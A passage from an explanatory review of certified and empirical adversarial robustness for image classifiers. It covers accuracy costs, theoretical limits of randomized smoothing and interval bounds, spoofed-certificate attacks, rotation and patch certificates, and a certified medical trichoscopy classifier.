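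The gap is smaller under L2 changes of 0.5. Bunzel's 20 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models average 91.8% clean accuracy and 76.4% accuracy under attack. The best competing method that Emmanouilidis and colleagues list, a group of smoothed networks, has 72.6% clean accuracy and 60.2% certified accuracy.

Bunzel's 30 ImageNet models cannot be compared fairly with the results in the ImageNet table because the norms differ. The models average 46.7% under L-infinity attacks of 4/255. These attacks can move a standard-size image an L2 distance of about 6, much further than any certificate in that table covers, but they cannot make the large changes to single pixels that an L2 attack can.

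### The clean accuracy lost to adversarial training

Developers of adversarially trained models usually report clean accuracy without saying how accurate the model would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 models, mainly by comparing each one with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design and with the most accurate ordinarily trained model of any design.

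| Images and attack limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy under attack (%) | Loss against similar design (points) | Loss against best model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 29.5 |

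The comparison with similar designs better measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the most accurate models may do better due to a newer architecture or more training data. It is still approximate, because for about half of the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points, while the other three averages change by about half a point or less.

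The averages also include many old models. MeanSparse's clean accuracy of 93.6% is only about 2 points below the 95.3% to 96.0% that Bunzel gives for smaller, ordinarily trained networks of the same family. SortNet and AD-CERT are more than 40 points below those networks. (One caption in *VanillaBench* puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at 64% clean accuracy or less, but the paper's own tables contradict this.)

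Bunzel argues that a company might accept a loss of 2 points of accuracy as insurance against attacks, while a loss of 10 could make the model unusable. Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 88% and raises accuracy under attack from zero to 53%, the model gets more inputs right overall once attackers alter more than about 12% of them. A lower share would justify the training if errors caused by attackers did more harm than ordinary ones.

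Adversarial training with a ten-step attack on every training image takes about eleven times as much computation per update as ordinary training. After training, the network is no slower than an ordinary one.

### The cost of testing

Automated attacks take much less computation than smoothing certificates. One of the HyCAS tests ran two versions of a gradient search, each taking 20 steps from each of five starting points, for a total of 200 steps per image. A gradient step takes roughly as much computation as three ordinary runs of the model, so the test needs the equivalent of about 600 runs, compared with 100,100 for a certificate. If the defence is randomized and the tester averages each gradient over 20 draws of noise, as Lecuyer and colleagues did, the test needs about 12,000.

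Testing takes a lot of work when people have to design the attacks. More than 500 people took part in Nasr and colleagues' competition, and just one working day from each would add up to over two years of work for one person. A changed defence also needs a new adaptive attack, whereas a developer can certify a changed smoothed classifier by rerunning the same program.

A company runs attack tests, or measures certified accuracy, only when it releases or changes a model. But a system that acts only on certified predictions must compute a new certificate for every input, which takes about 100,000 runs of the model with smoothing.

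## Whether the cost can be removed or is a mathematical limit

The accuracy losses measured so far could have three explanations. Robust classifiers may have to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, certified classifiers may have to lose even more accuracy than classifiers that are robust without a proof, or current methods may lose more accuracy than necessary. A limit on robust classifiers would apply to every defence, while a limit on one kind of proof would apply only to defences that use it.

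### A task on which robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task on which no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. Each input is a list of numbers with the label +1 or −1. The first number equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other numbers is the label times a small constant, η, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

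Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak numbers and η is 0.03. Each has the right sign 51% of the time. But the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary classifier will use it.

An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can shift the average from around 0.03 to around −0.03, which makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the first number, because that would take a change of more than 1.

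A better classifier cannot avoid this problem. After the attack, an input with the label +1 usually has a first number of +1 and weak numbers typical of −1. An unattacked input with the label −1 looks the same when its first number is wrong, so a classifier that labels the attacked input correctly must mislabel the unattacked one. The first number is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times the error rate on unattacked inputs.

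A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first number has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data cannot change these limits, because they come from the task itself.

Tsipras and colleagues found that, on real images, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full training sets. These results fit their explanation but do not prove that photographs have the same structure as the artificial task.

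### Whether real classes are far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied that the classes in real image collections do not overlap in this way. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of the ImageNet classes.

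| Images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances are more than twice the attack limit, so the norm balls around differently labelled images do not overlap.

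Yang and colleagues proved that separated classes allow perfect robustness. Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A change smaller than r leaves an input closer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier labels every input correctly, even after such a change.

The proof needs the distance to every possible cat or dog, not just those in the collection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. Separation is also an easy condition to satisfy. The L-infinity distance between two CIFAR-10 images is the largest of 3,072 differences, so even pictures of similar cats are usually far apart. If someone labelled the pictures at random, the classes would still be separated, except for near-duplicates,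 but no classifier could learn to predict the labels of new pictures. Separation therefore shows that small attacks do not make the benchmark images ambiguous, but it does not show that a robust classifier can be learned from them.

The two theorems do not contradict each other, because Gaussian noise makes the classes overlap in the artificial task, and the attacker can move each weak number by the full distance between the class averages. The disagreement is about which theorem describes photographs better. People usually do not notice a change of 8/255, which is evidence that classes of photographs are separated. However, Tsipras and colleagues point out that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust model might match people and still be less accurate than an ordinary model.

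### A ceiling from ambiguous images

Some images have no certain label. A blurred photo of an animal's back might show a cat or a dog, so every classifier will sometimes mislabel such images. The lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on a task is called the task's Bayes error.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness raises the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve on a given distribution. A robust classifier must give the same label to every point in a ball around an image, so it can fail on a clear image that is close to an ambiguous one or to an image from another class. They model this by spreading each image's label over its ball, and prove that the Bayes error of the resulting distribution is never lower than that of the original.

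According to one calculation, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%, compared with the 62.84% that certified training had reached by 2023. The comparison makes sense for an L-infinity limit of about 2/255, since certified accuracy at 8/255 was much lower.

The first weakness of this limit is its strict definition of robustness. In the basic theorem, no classifier can be robust on an image whose label is at all uncertain. If 30% of images each have a 1% chance of belonging to another class, the Bayes error is only 0.3%, but the theorem limits robust accuracy to 70%. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, every input could belong to either class, so the theorem would set a limit of zero, although one simple classifier is 95% robust. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that certified accuracy, as researchers usually measure it, can exceed this limit, and they derive another formula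 for that measure.

The other weakness is that nobody knows the true distribution of images. Zhang and Sun estimated it for CIFAR-10 by placing a smooth bump of probability around each image and adding up the bumps. The images themselves are separated, so the overlap in the estimate comes from the bumps, and wider bumps produce more overlap. Without an estimated distribution, the theory gives a much weaker limit. For ten classes, the unavoidable robust error is at least 10/9 of the Bayes error, so a Bayes error of 5% would imply a robust error of at least about 5.6%.

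If the 67.49% ceiling is right, it applies to every defence, with or without a proof. Ladner and colleagues later reported a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255, just below the ceiling. But the adversarially trained MeanSparse network is 75.3% accurate under AutoAttack at the much larger limit of 8/255. Either AutoAttack missed failures on at least 7.8% of the images or the ceiling is too low. One network with a certified accuracy clearly above 67.49% would prove the ceiling wrong.

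A less strict requirement would reduce the loss of accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that are allowed to fail on a small share of the ball. The Bayes error then limits accuracy only as much as it would for full robustness over a much smaller ball. Such a classifier would resist most random changes, but an attacker could still search for the remaining failures.

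*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) uses simple examples to show how clean accuracy and robustness together determine a model's accuracy when every test input is perturbed. If a perturbation changes more than half of a model's predictions, higher clean accuracy makes the model less accurate on perturbed inputs. For example, if there are two labels and a perturbation reverses 60% of both right and wrong predictions, a model with 90% clean accuracy is right on 42% of perturbed inputs, and a model with 80% is right on 44%. This arithmetic describes a given model and does not limit how accurate a better one could be.

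### Whether a proof must cost more than robustness

In principle, proving that a classifier is robust need not lower its accuracy any further than making it robust does. Given enough time, a complete verifier certifies every image on which a network is robust. Dividing the margin of Yang and colleagues' nearest-class classifier by its Lipschitz constant also gives a certificate, as in a Lipschitz network. So if real classes are separated, there is a perfectly accurate classifier with a certificate for every image.

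Practical methods lose more because they have to finish in a reasonable time and use limited information about the network. For randomized smoothing, researchers have calculated how this loss depends on the number of values in an image.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives an L2 radius. Dividing that radius by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the largest L-infinity attack it covers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An L2 radius of 1 therefore covers changes of up to 1/388, or 0.66/255, to every value. An L-infinity attack of 4/255 can move the same image an L2 distance of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 1 covers an L-infinity attack of 4.6/255.

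With 100,000 votes, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.81 times the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 6.1 would therefore require a standard deviation of at least 1.6, which is more than the full range from black to white.

### Why other kinds of noise do not help

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, asked whether a different kind of noise could avoid this problem. They considered noise drawn independently for each value, with the same standard deviation σ, and a base classifier that uses only the sum of the values. If the image has d values, the noise changes the sum by about σ × √d, because most of the random changes cancel out. An attacker who raises every value by ε changes the sum by ε × d, which exceeds the effect of the noise once ε is above about σ/√d.

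For the image above and a σ of 0.5, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 194. If the base classifier gives the right label to 99% of noisy copies, the attacker has to move the sum by 2.33 standard deviations, or 452. The attacker can do this by raising every value by 0.003, or 0.76/255.

Changing the shape of the noise does little to increase the certified radius, because the sum of many independent numbers is close to Gaussian whatever distribution they come from. When the top label has 99% of the votes and the runner-up has 1%, Kumar and colleagues' bound implies that no noise of this kind can certify more than about three times the radius Gaussian noise does. Some kinds do much worse than Gaussian noise. If σ is 0.5 and the noise on each value is uniform, the L-infinity radius for the large image is below 0.003/255 even with a unanimous vote.

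*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) describes several related results. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that noise strong enough to certify large images would make the classifier trivial. A group led by Greg Yang generalized the bound by Kumar and colleagues, and other researchers extended it to noise that is equally likely in every direction.

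These theorems do not mean that adding pixels always weakens the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues keep the noise level fixed, but larger pictures can tolerate more noise. In the example by Cohen and colleagues, doubling a picture's width and height doubles its L2 radius, which is just enough to keep the L-infinity radius the same if the extra pixels only repeat what is already there.

Another way to avoid the limit is to smooth in fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) first removes features that carry little information about the data but could be exploited by an attacker. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and derives a certified radius for the original image. The remaining dimensions must still contain the details that distinguish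 the classes.

### Certificates that use more than the votes

The bounds by Kumar and colleagues limit the radius that can be proved from vote shares alone, since such a proof must hold for every classifier with the same shares. Additional information about a particular classifier can make it possible to prove a larger radius.

A proof that uses samples at two noise levels can certify a larger radius than a proof that uses only one. In an extreme example from Cohen and colleagues, the base classifier gives label B only to inputs near zero and label A to all others. With a noise level of 1, A gets 54% of the votes at zero, but the certified radius is only 0.1, because a classifier with a flat boundary at that distance would get the same votes. Now suppose the program also samples with a noise level of 0.3. The flat boundary would give A 63% of these votes, but the real classifier gives A only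 4%. The second sample therefore rules out the flat boundary that limited the radius to 0.1.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a practical method. The classifier still predicts with one kind of noise, but the certificate also uses its votes under a second kind, such as noise limited to smaller changes. If the base classifier is right on nearly all the smaller changes, the certificate no longer has to allow for many wrong labels close to the image.

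Li and colleagues proved that the certified radius can grow with the size of the image. If the base classifier makes no errors within a ball that contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise, the L2 radius for sufficiently large images is at least 0.02 × σ × √d, where d is the number of values in the image. For 150,528 values, this lower bound is 7.8σ. The corresponding bound on the L-infinity radius is 0.02σ regardless of image size. The result requires a special kind of noise whose overall size varies widely, whereas ordinary Gaussian noise in many dimensions almost always has nearly the same size.

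Sampling removes much of this advantage, because no finite sample can show that the base classifier makes no errors. The method splits the usual 100,000 samples equally between the two kinds of noise. Even if the classifier is right on all 50,000 samples with the second kind, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.015% at the required confidence. Li and colleagues found that this uncertainty quickly suppresses the radius's growth with image size, although more samples increase the radius.

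The table shows the effect on certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 2, for networks trained on noisy images.

| Images | Votes from one kind of noise (%) | Votes from two kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet | 13.7 | 18.7 |

Both columns use the special noise. Cohen and colleagues had already certified 19% of ImageNet images at this radius with ordinary Gaussian noise and a single sample. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary noise with strong training matches or slightly outperforms their method. They suggest that training designed for double sampling could change this.

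Ettedgui and colleagues proved that, with enough extra kinds of noise, this approach can bring the certificate as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The extra noise is used only for certification, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. They also tested three CIFAR-10 networks and found that, for nearly half of the correctly classified images, the right label's share of the votes rose as the noise got slightly larger. This is a sign that votes from one kind of noise understate robustness.

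The general proof by Ettedgui and colleagues divides the space of images into small cells and samples each one separately, which is impossible in practice. Even halving the range of each CIFAR-10 value would produce about 10^925 cells. If the designer knows that the boundary between two labels is a cone with its tip at the image, two kinds of noise are enough to find its exact shape. Real networks have more complicated boundaries, and Ettedgui and colleagues say much work remains before anyone can compute such certificates. The dimension limit therefore applies to proofs based on vote shares alone. A practical certificate that kept its L-infinity radius on large images, at a normal number of samples, would show that smoothing itself can avoid the limit.

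### What intervals cannot express

Interval bounds have a different limit, which appears even in a network with one input number, one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output. As the input increases, each unit's value either never falls or never rises, so its interval is exactly the range between its values at the two ends of the input range. The output's interval adds up these ranges, so it is at least as wide as the total distance the output travels up and down.

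Suppose the output starts at 0.1, and five times rises to 0.3 and falls back to 0.1. It stays between 0.1 and 0.3 but travels a total distance of 2. The interval is centred on the average of the output's two end values, which is 0.1, so at its narrowest it runs from −0.9 to 1.1. If the label depends on whether the output is positive, intervals cannot certify the label, whatever weights produce this output.

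This is a limit on the functions that intervals can certify, but another function may give the same labels without the zigzag. The argument can also fail for deeper networks, because later ReLUs cut off the negative part of an interval. To prove a limit on accuracy, someone would have to show that no network can both classify realistic images correctly and have tight enough intervals. Zhang and Sun mention earlier attempts to derive such a limit from the limitations of particular bounding methods, but regarded the general question as open.

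SortNet, a Lipschitz network, certifies about 5 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 than the methods that train with intervals, so the plateau in certified training at that radius does not seem to be a limit on all proofs.

### Losses that come from training

Yang and colleagues also examined the training methods as a possible cause of the lost accuracy. Under attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 93.5% of training images correctly but only 43.5% of test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images.

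They tried to reduce this gap by combining dropout with several robust training methods. Dropout is a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. One of the robust training methods, TRADES, penalizes a network for changing its output within the ball. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attack used only ten steps, so a stronger one might lower the figures.

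| Images and training method | Clean, without dropout | Clean, with dropout | Under attack, without dropout | Under attack, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.9 | 94.1 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.6 | 86.4 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5 | 85.2 | 43.5 | 43.1 |

On SVHN, a change in training recovered some of both clean accuracy and robustness, so at least part of the original loss was avoidable. MeanSparse is stronger evidence that the loss can be avoided, because it loses only about 2 percentage points of clean accuracy. However, its accuracy under attack is still 18 points below its clean accuracy.

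The remaining loss could persist even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, because it may be too hard to find. Yang and colleagues cite a task that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues constructed, on which finding such a classifier takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate. The distance between classes does not establish whether photographs present the same difficulty, but training a network that is as robust as it is accurate would show that they do not.

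## Whether the guarantee covers the attacks that matter

A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. For most of the evasion defences described so far, these are small changes measured by a norm. Even a certificate that didn't reduce accuracy and took no computing time would be of little use if real attacks fell outside its threat model.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers usually don't limit themselves to changes that nobody could notice. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to, and found no convincing example. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped to introduce the norm ball as a simple test problem, hoping that solutions to it would carry over to harder ones.

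### Attackers outside the norm ball

People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video. Their viewers notice the difference but don't mind it. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show the camera anything.

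Research papers often give the example of a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign with subtle markings. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to allow for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Suppose a white picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains a black vertical line one pixel wide. Moving the line sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it turns one column of pixels from black to white and another from white to black. The L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is about 37. The ImageNet certificates in the earlier tables stop at an L2 radius of 3.

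Gilmer and colleagues tested this objection on Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. They changed only background pixels away from the pen strokes. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the network. A certificate for the 0.3 limit would not have covered these changes either.

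An attacker can even submit unaltered inputs until the model misclassifies one. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean accuracy misclassifies one picture in 20, so the attacker needs about 20 tries. SortNet, which has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the earlier comparison, misclassifies 45% of clean pictures, so the attacker needs about two. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence which lowers clean accuracy should count as less secure unless its developers can show otherwise.

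Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper includes his view separately. He argues that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method finds an error for most images in one calculation, and the same error often works on other models. He thinks developers should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose the model accordingly.

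### Inputs from another source

Certified accuracy also depends on where the test images come from. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. However, their theorem assumes that the attacker starts with an input from the same distribution as the test images and moves it within the norm ball, and that inputs with different true labels are at least two radii apart.

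A photograph from a different camera doesn't meet the first assumption. The network may misclassify it and still compute a valid certificate. Medical images often have this problem. Koleilat (2026) notes that they vary between scanners and patient groups, and that models often do worse when the scanner or patient group changes.

### Spoofed certificates

An attacker who can leave the norm ball can also obtain a certificate for the wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) demonstrated this in *Breaking certified defenses* with their Shadow Attack. Against randomized smoothing, the attack searches for a change to the input that makes the base classifier give the same wrong label to as many of 400 noisy copies as possible. The certificate for that label is larger when more copies receive it.

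The Shadow Attack has no fixed limit on the norm of the change. Penalties in the search keep the change smooth across the picture and encourage it to lighten or darken red, green and blue equally, which preserves the colour balance. The changes are large in L2 distance, but the pictures still look natural. One version allowed the change to differ slightly between the three colours, and it fooled the classifier on every test image on which it had not abstained. A stricter version, which allowed only grey changes, succeeded on 98.5%.

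The table gives the average certified L2 radius for unaltered images and for attacked images with wrong labels.

| Images | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

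Ghiasi and colleagues describe the spoofed radii as larger on average, which is true in five of the seven rows. The two exceptions may arise because the ImageNet search covered only ten of the possible wrong labels. Even there, a system could not reliably detect the attack by rejecting small radii. With σ = 0.5, the radii of both spoofed and genuine pictures vary by about 0.2 around their averages, so a strict threshold would also reject many genuine pictures.

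Deterministic certificates have the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training that uses interval bounds. For the larger networks at an L-infinity limit of 2/255, about 50% of attacked images received a wrong label and a certificate, while 46% of unaltered images received the right label and a certificate. At 8/255 the figures were 33% and 29%. (The paper's text gives roughly 15% for attacked images at the smaller limit, which doesn't match its own table.)

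None of this contradicts a theorem. A certificate with a radius of 0.65 guarantees that the network gives the same label to every image within 0.65 of the one it received. For a spoofed image, that label is wrong. The original photograph is further away. If the network classified the original correctly, the certificate proves that the attacker moved it by more than 0.65. Mangal and colleagues prove that a certified input is never an adversarial example, but their proof assumes that the original is within the certified radius.

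The attack does show that a certificate is not reliable evidence that nobody has tampered with an image. In Lecuyer and colleagues' example of a venue that uses face recognition, someone who could feed a spoofed picture into the system would get in without a human check, while staff would check honest visitors whose photographs were poor. Ghiasi and colleagues edited image files, and making the same change in front of a camera would be harder.

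Publishing a certified radius with every prediction can also help an attacker who wants the smallest change to an image that will alter its label. No change within the radius can alter the label, so the attacker need not search there. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates to find small adversarial examples. It found the smallest ones 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller.

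### The case for norm-ball certificates

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers don't limit themselves to norm balls and that few organizations have adopted certified defences. They still defend the research, mainly by arguing that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for security. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a network that fails against small changes also fails against the stronger attacker.

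The logic is sound, but it leaves out the accuracy lost in meeting the requirement. A certified network that loses 40 points of clean accuracy, as SortNet does, becomes much easier to fool with unaltered inputs. The argument works better for MeanSparse, the adversarially trained network that loses about 2 points, but MeanSparse has no certificate.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that other kinds of robustness can be built on norm balls. For example, the set of all rotated versions of a picture isn't a norm ball, but the angle is a single number, so a limit on it is a one-dimensional norm ball. Later parts of this section show that this approach works. Mangal and colleagues also cite evidence that training against norm-bounded changes improves resistance to other changes. This benefit is less dependable, since the digit network with altered backgrounds is a clear counterexample.

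Another argument is that nobody can define similarity between pictures in general. If a second network judged whether two pictures showed the same thing, an attacker could fool both networks at once, and any certificate that relied on the judge would be unsound. This explains why researchers certify norm balls instead of "everything that looks the same". But attackers can still go outside those balls, and some changes that people care about, such as rotation, can be defined exactly.

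Mangal and colleagues also connect robustness with using the right evidence. They imagine a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. Relying on a faint adversarial pattern is a similar mistake, because the pattern means nothing to people but changes the label. However, a certificate that covers only small changes rules out only faint cues like this. Removing a tennis ball is a large change, so a network could have a certificate for every picture of a dog and still use tennis balls to recognize dogs.

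Other reported benefits of robustness include better adaptation to new tasks and predictions that are easier to interpret. These are reasons to train robust networks whether or not anyone computes a certificate.

Their argument about the safety of whole systems gives certificates a more direct role. Studies of machines that steer by camera have found that networks tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are robust, so a controller could rely more on those predictions. The PixelDP results on CIFAR-10 fit this, since the model was more accurate on the images it could certify. Ghiasi and colleagues showed that the connection does not hold when an attacker chooses the input. A certificate can therefore be a useful sign of reliability on ordinary inputs, but it is a poor one where someone has a reason to manipulate them.

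### Certificates for rotation, blur and brightness

Researchers have extended randomized smoothing to some changes that norm balls don't cover. *TSS*, by Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), considers an attacker who applies a known transformation to the whole picture and chooses only its setting, such as the angle of a rotation. The certificate is a range of settings within which the label can't change. Such attacks need no skill, since random brightness changes of up to 40% cut the accuracy of a leading ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%.

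Brightness is the simplest case. Adding 0.1 to every pixel value and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3, as long as no value reaches pure black or white. The program can therefore give each copy of the picture a random brightness shift, instead of random noise on each pixel, and count the votes. An attacker who changes the brightness just moves the centre of the random shifts, so Cohen and colleagues' proof applies in one dimension. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the top label gets 99% of the votes, the label is safe for any shift of up to 0.2 × 2.33 = 0.47. In a standard-size ImageNet picture, that shift is an L2 distance of about 180.

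Li and colleagues call a transformation "resolvable" if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another setting. Gaussian blur qualifies because two blurs equal one blur whose squared width is the sum of the two squared widths. An attacker can add blur but can't subtract it, so random blur amounts from an exponential distribution, which are never negative, work better here than Gaussian ones. When the winning class gets 99% of the votes, the certificate extends to 3.9 standard deviations of the random amount, compared with 2.3 under the Gaussian formula.

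Rotation is harder to certify because the new pixels fall between the old ones, and the program has to estimate their values. Two turns of 10 degrees therefore produce a slightly different picture from one turn of 20. Li and colleagues sample the permitted angles at close intervals, calculate an upper limit on how much the picture can differ between neighbouring samples, and require certificates large enough to cover that difference. On ImageNet, they certified 30.4% of images against every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

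That figure is comparable to what smoothing achieves for small L2 changes, and a person can see the difference between the pictures the guarantee covers. But the guarantee holds only for the transformation in the formula. Tilting the camera also changes the lighting, the perspective and the edges of the picture, and a certificate for digital rotation doesn't cover these changes. Li and colleagues certify some combinations of transformations. They also report that their models resisted types of image damage that were not in the training data, but this result is empirical.

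### Certificates against stickers

A sticker on an object can change some pixels completely and leave the rest alone. The usual threat model for this attack lets the attacker place a patch of limited size, with any contents, anywhere in the picture. A voting argument like the one Levine and Feizi used against poisoned training data certifies robustness to such patches.

Suppose the picture is 32 pixels wide. A network classifies it 32 times, each time using only a vertical band four pixels wide that starts at a different column and wraps around at the edge. Each result counts as one vote. A patch five pixels wide overlaps at most eight of these bands (5 + 4 − 1), so it can change at most eight votes. If "cat" has 25 votes and "dog" has 7, the worst patch still leaves cat ahead by 17 to 15. The prediction is therefore certified wherever the patch is placed and whatever is printed on it. The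 method uses no random sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty, and it takes 32 runs of the network instead of 100,000.

Each vote is based on only an eighth of the picture, which limits its accuracy. Wider bands would help, but a patch would overlap more of them. The threat model also allows only one patch. Two separate stickers of this size could change 16 votes, enough to turn even a unanimous result into a tie, so this design could not certify any prediction against them.

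### A certified classifier for hair loss

Medical imaging is a useful test of the practical value of these guarantees, because people who rely on the classifier usually worry more about accidents than attackers. In December 2026, Business News This Week carried an announcement from EigenOrbit, which had worked with dermatologists in Trieste on a certified classifier for trichoscopy, the examination of hair and scalp through a magnifying camera. The underlying paper is *Quantum-inspired orthogonal adapters for certifiably robust medical image classification*.

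The collection had images from only 143 patients, too few to train a certified network from scratch, so the team adapted BRONet, the Lipschitz network by Lai and colleagues, which was pretrained on ImageNet. Ordinary adaptation methods weaken its certificates. LoRA, for example, adds a small trainable correction to the existing weights, and the corrected layers can stretch the distances between inputs. When they do, the Lipschitz constant rises and the certified radius shrinks in proportion.

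EigenOrbit's adapter consists of small gates that each rotate a pair of numbers by a trainable angle. Rotations preserve distances, so the network keeps its Lipschitz bound whatever angles it learns. For a layer with 2,048 values, the adapter has 11 rounds of 1,024 pairs, or 11,264 angles, while a full matrix would have about 4.2 million weights. The design comes from quantum computing but runs on ordinary hardware.

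The announcement gives these results for diagnosing the type of hair loss, in per cent:

| Method of adaptation | Clean accuracy | Certified at L2 36/255 | Certified at L2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenOrbit's adapter | 80.4 | 63.8 | 20.4 |
| LoRA | 71.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Retraining all the weights | 82.5 | 35.6 | 0 |

Attacks found no failure within any certified radius, as expected. Compared with full retraining, the adapter lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points and raised the share of images certified at the smaller radius by 28 points. That is a strong result for an engineer choosing among these three methods.

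A clinic learns much less from the 63.8%. The announcement introduces the problem with three everyday causes of changed diagnoses: a slight rotation, a second photograph of the same area, and recompression of the file. The certificate doesn't cover any of these in general. If the network receives pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, a radius of 36/255 allows a change of less than a tenth of one level out of 255 in each colour value when the change is spread evenly. Recompression that altered each value by one level would change the picture by nearly 11 times the certified radius. A rotation certificate like the one Li and colleagues developed would be closer to the stated need.

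The clinic could measure these effects directly by photographing each patient twice, turning the camera slightly, saving the files at several quality settings and counting how often the diagnosis changes. This test would cover changes that will happen every day, but it would prove nothing about a clever attacker.

The number of patients, 143, is another limit. Images of the same scalp are much alike, so several images of one patient provide less evidence than the same number of images of different patients. If a fifth of the patients, 29 people, were in the test set and each counted once, a result of 63.8% would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. If images of the same patient appeared in both training and testing, the network could also do well by recognizing the scalp. The announcement lists validation by patient, on larger collections, as a next step. The comparison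 between the three methods is less affected if they used the same images.

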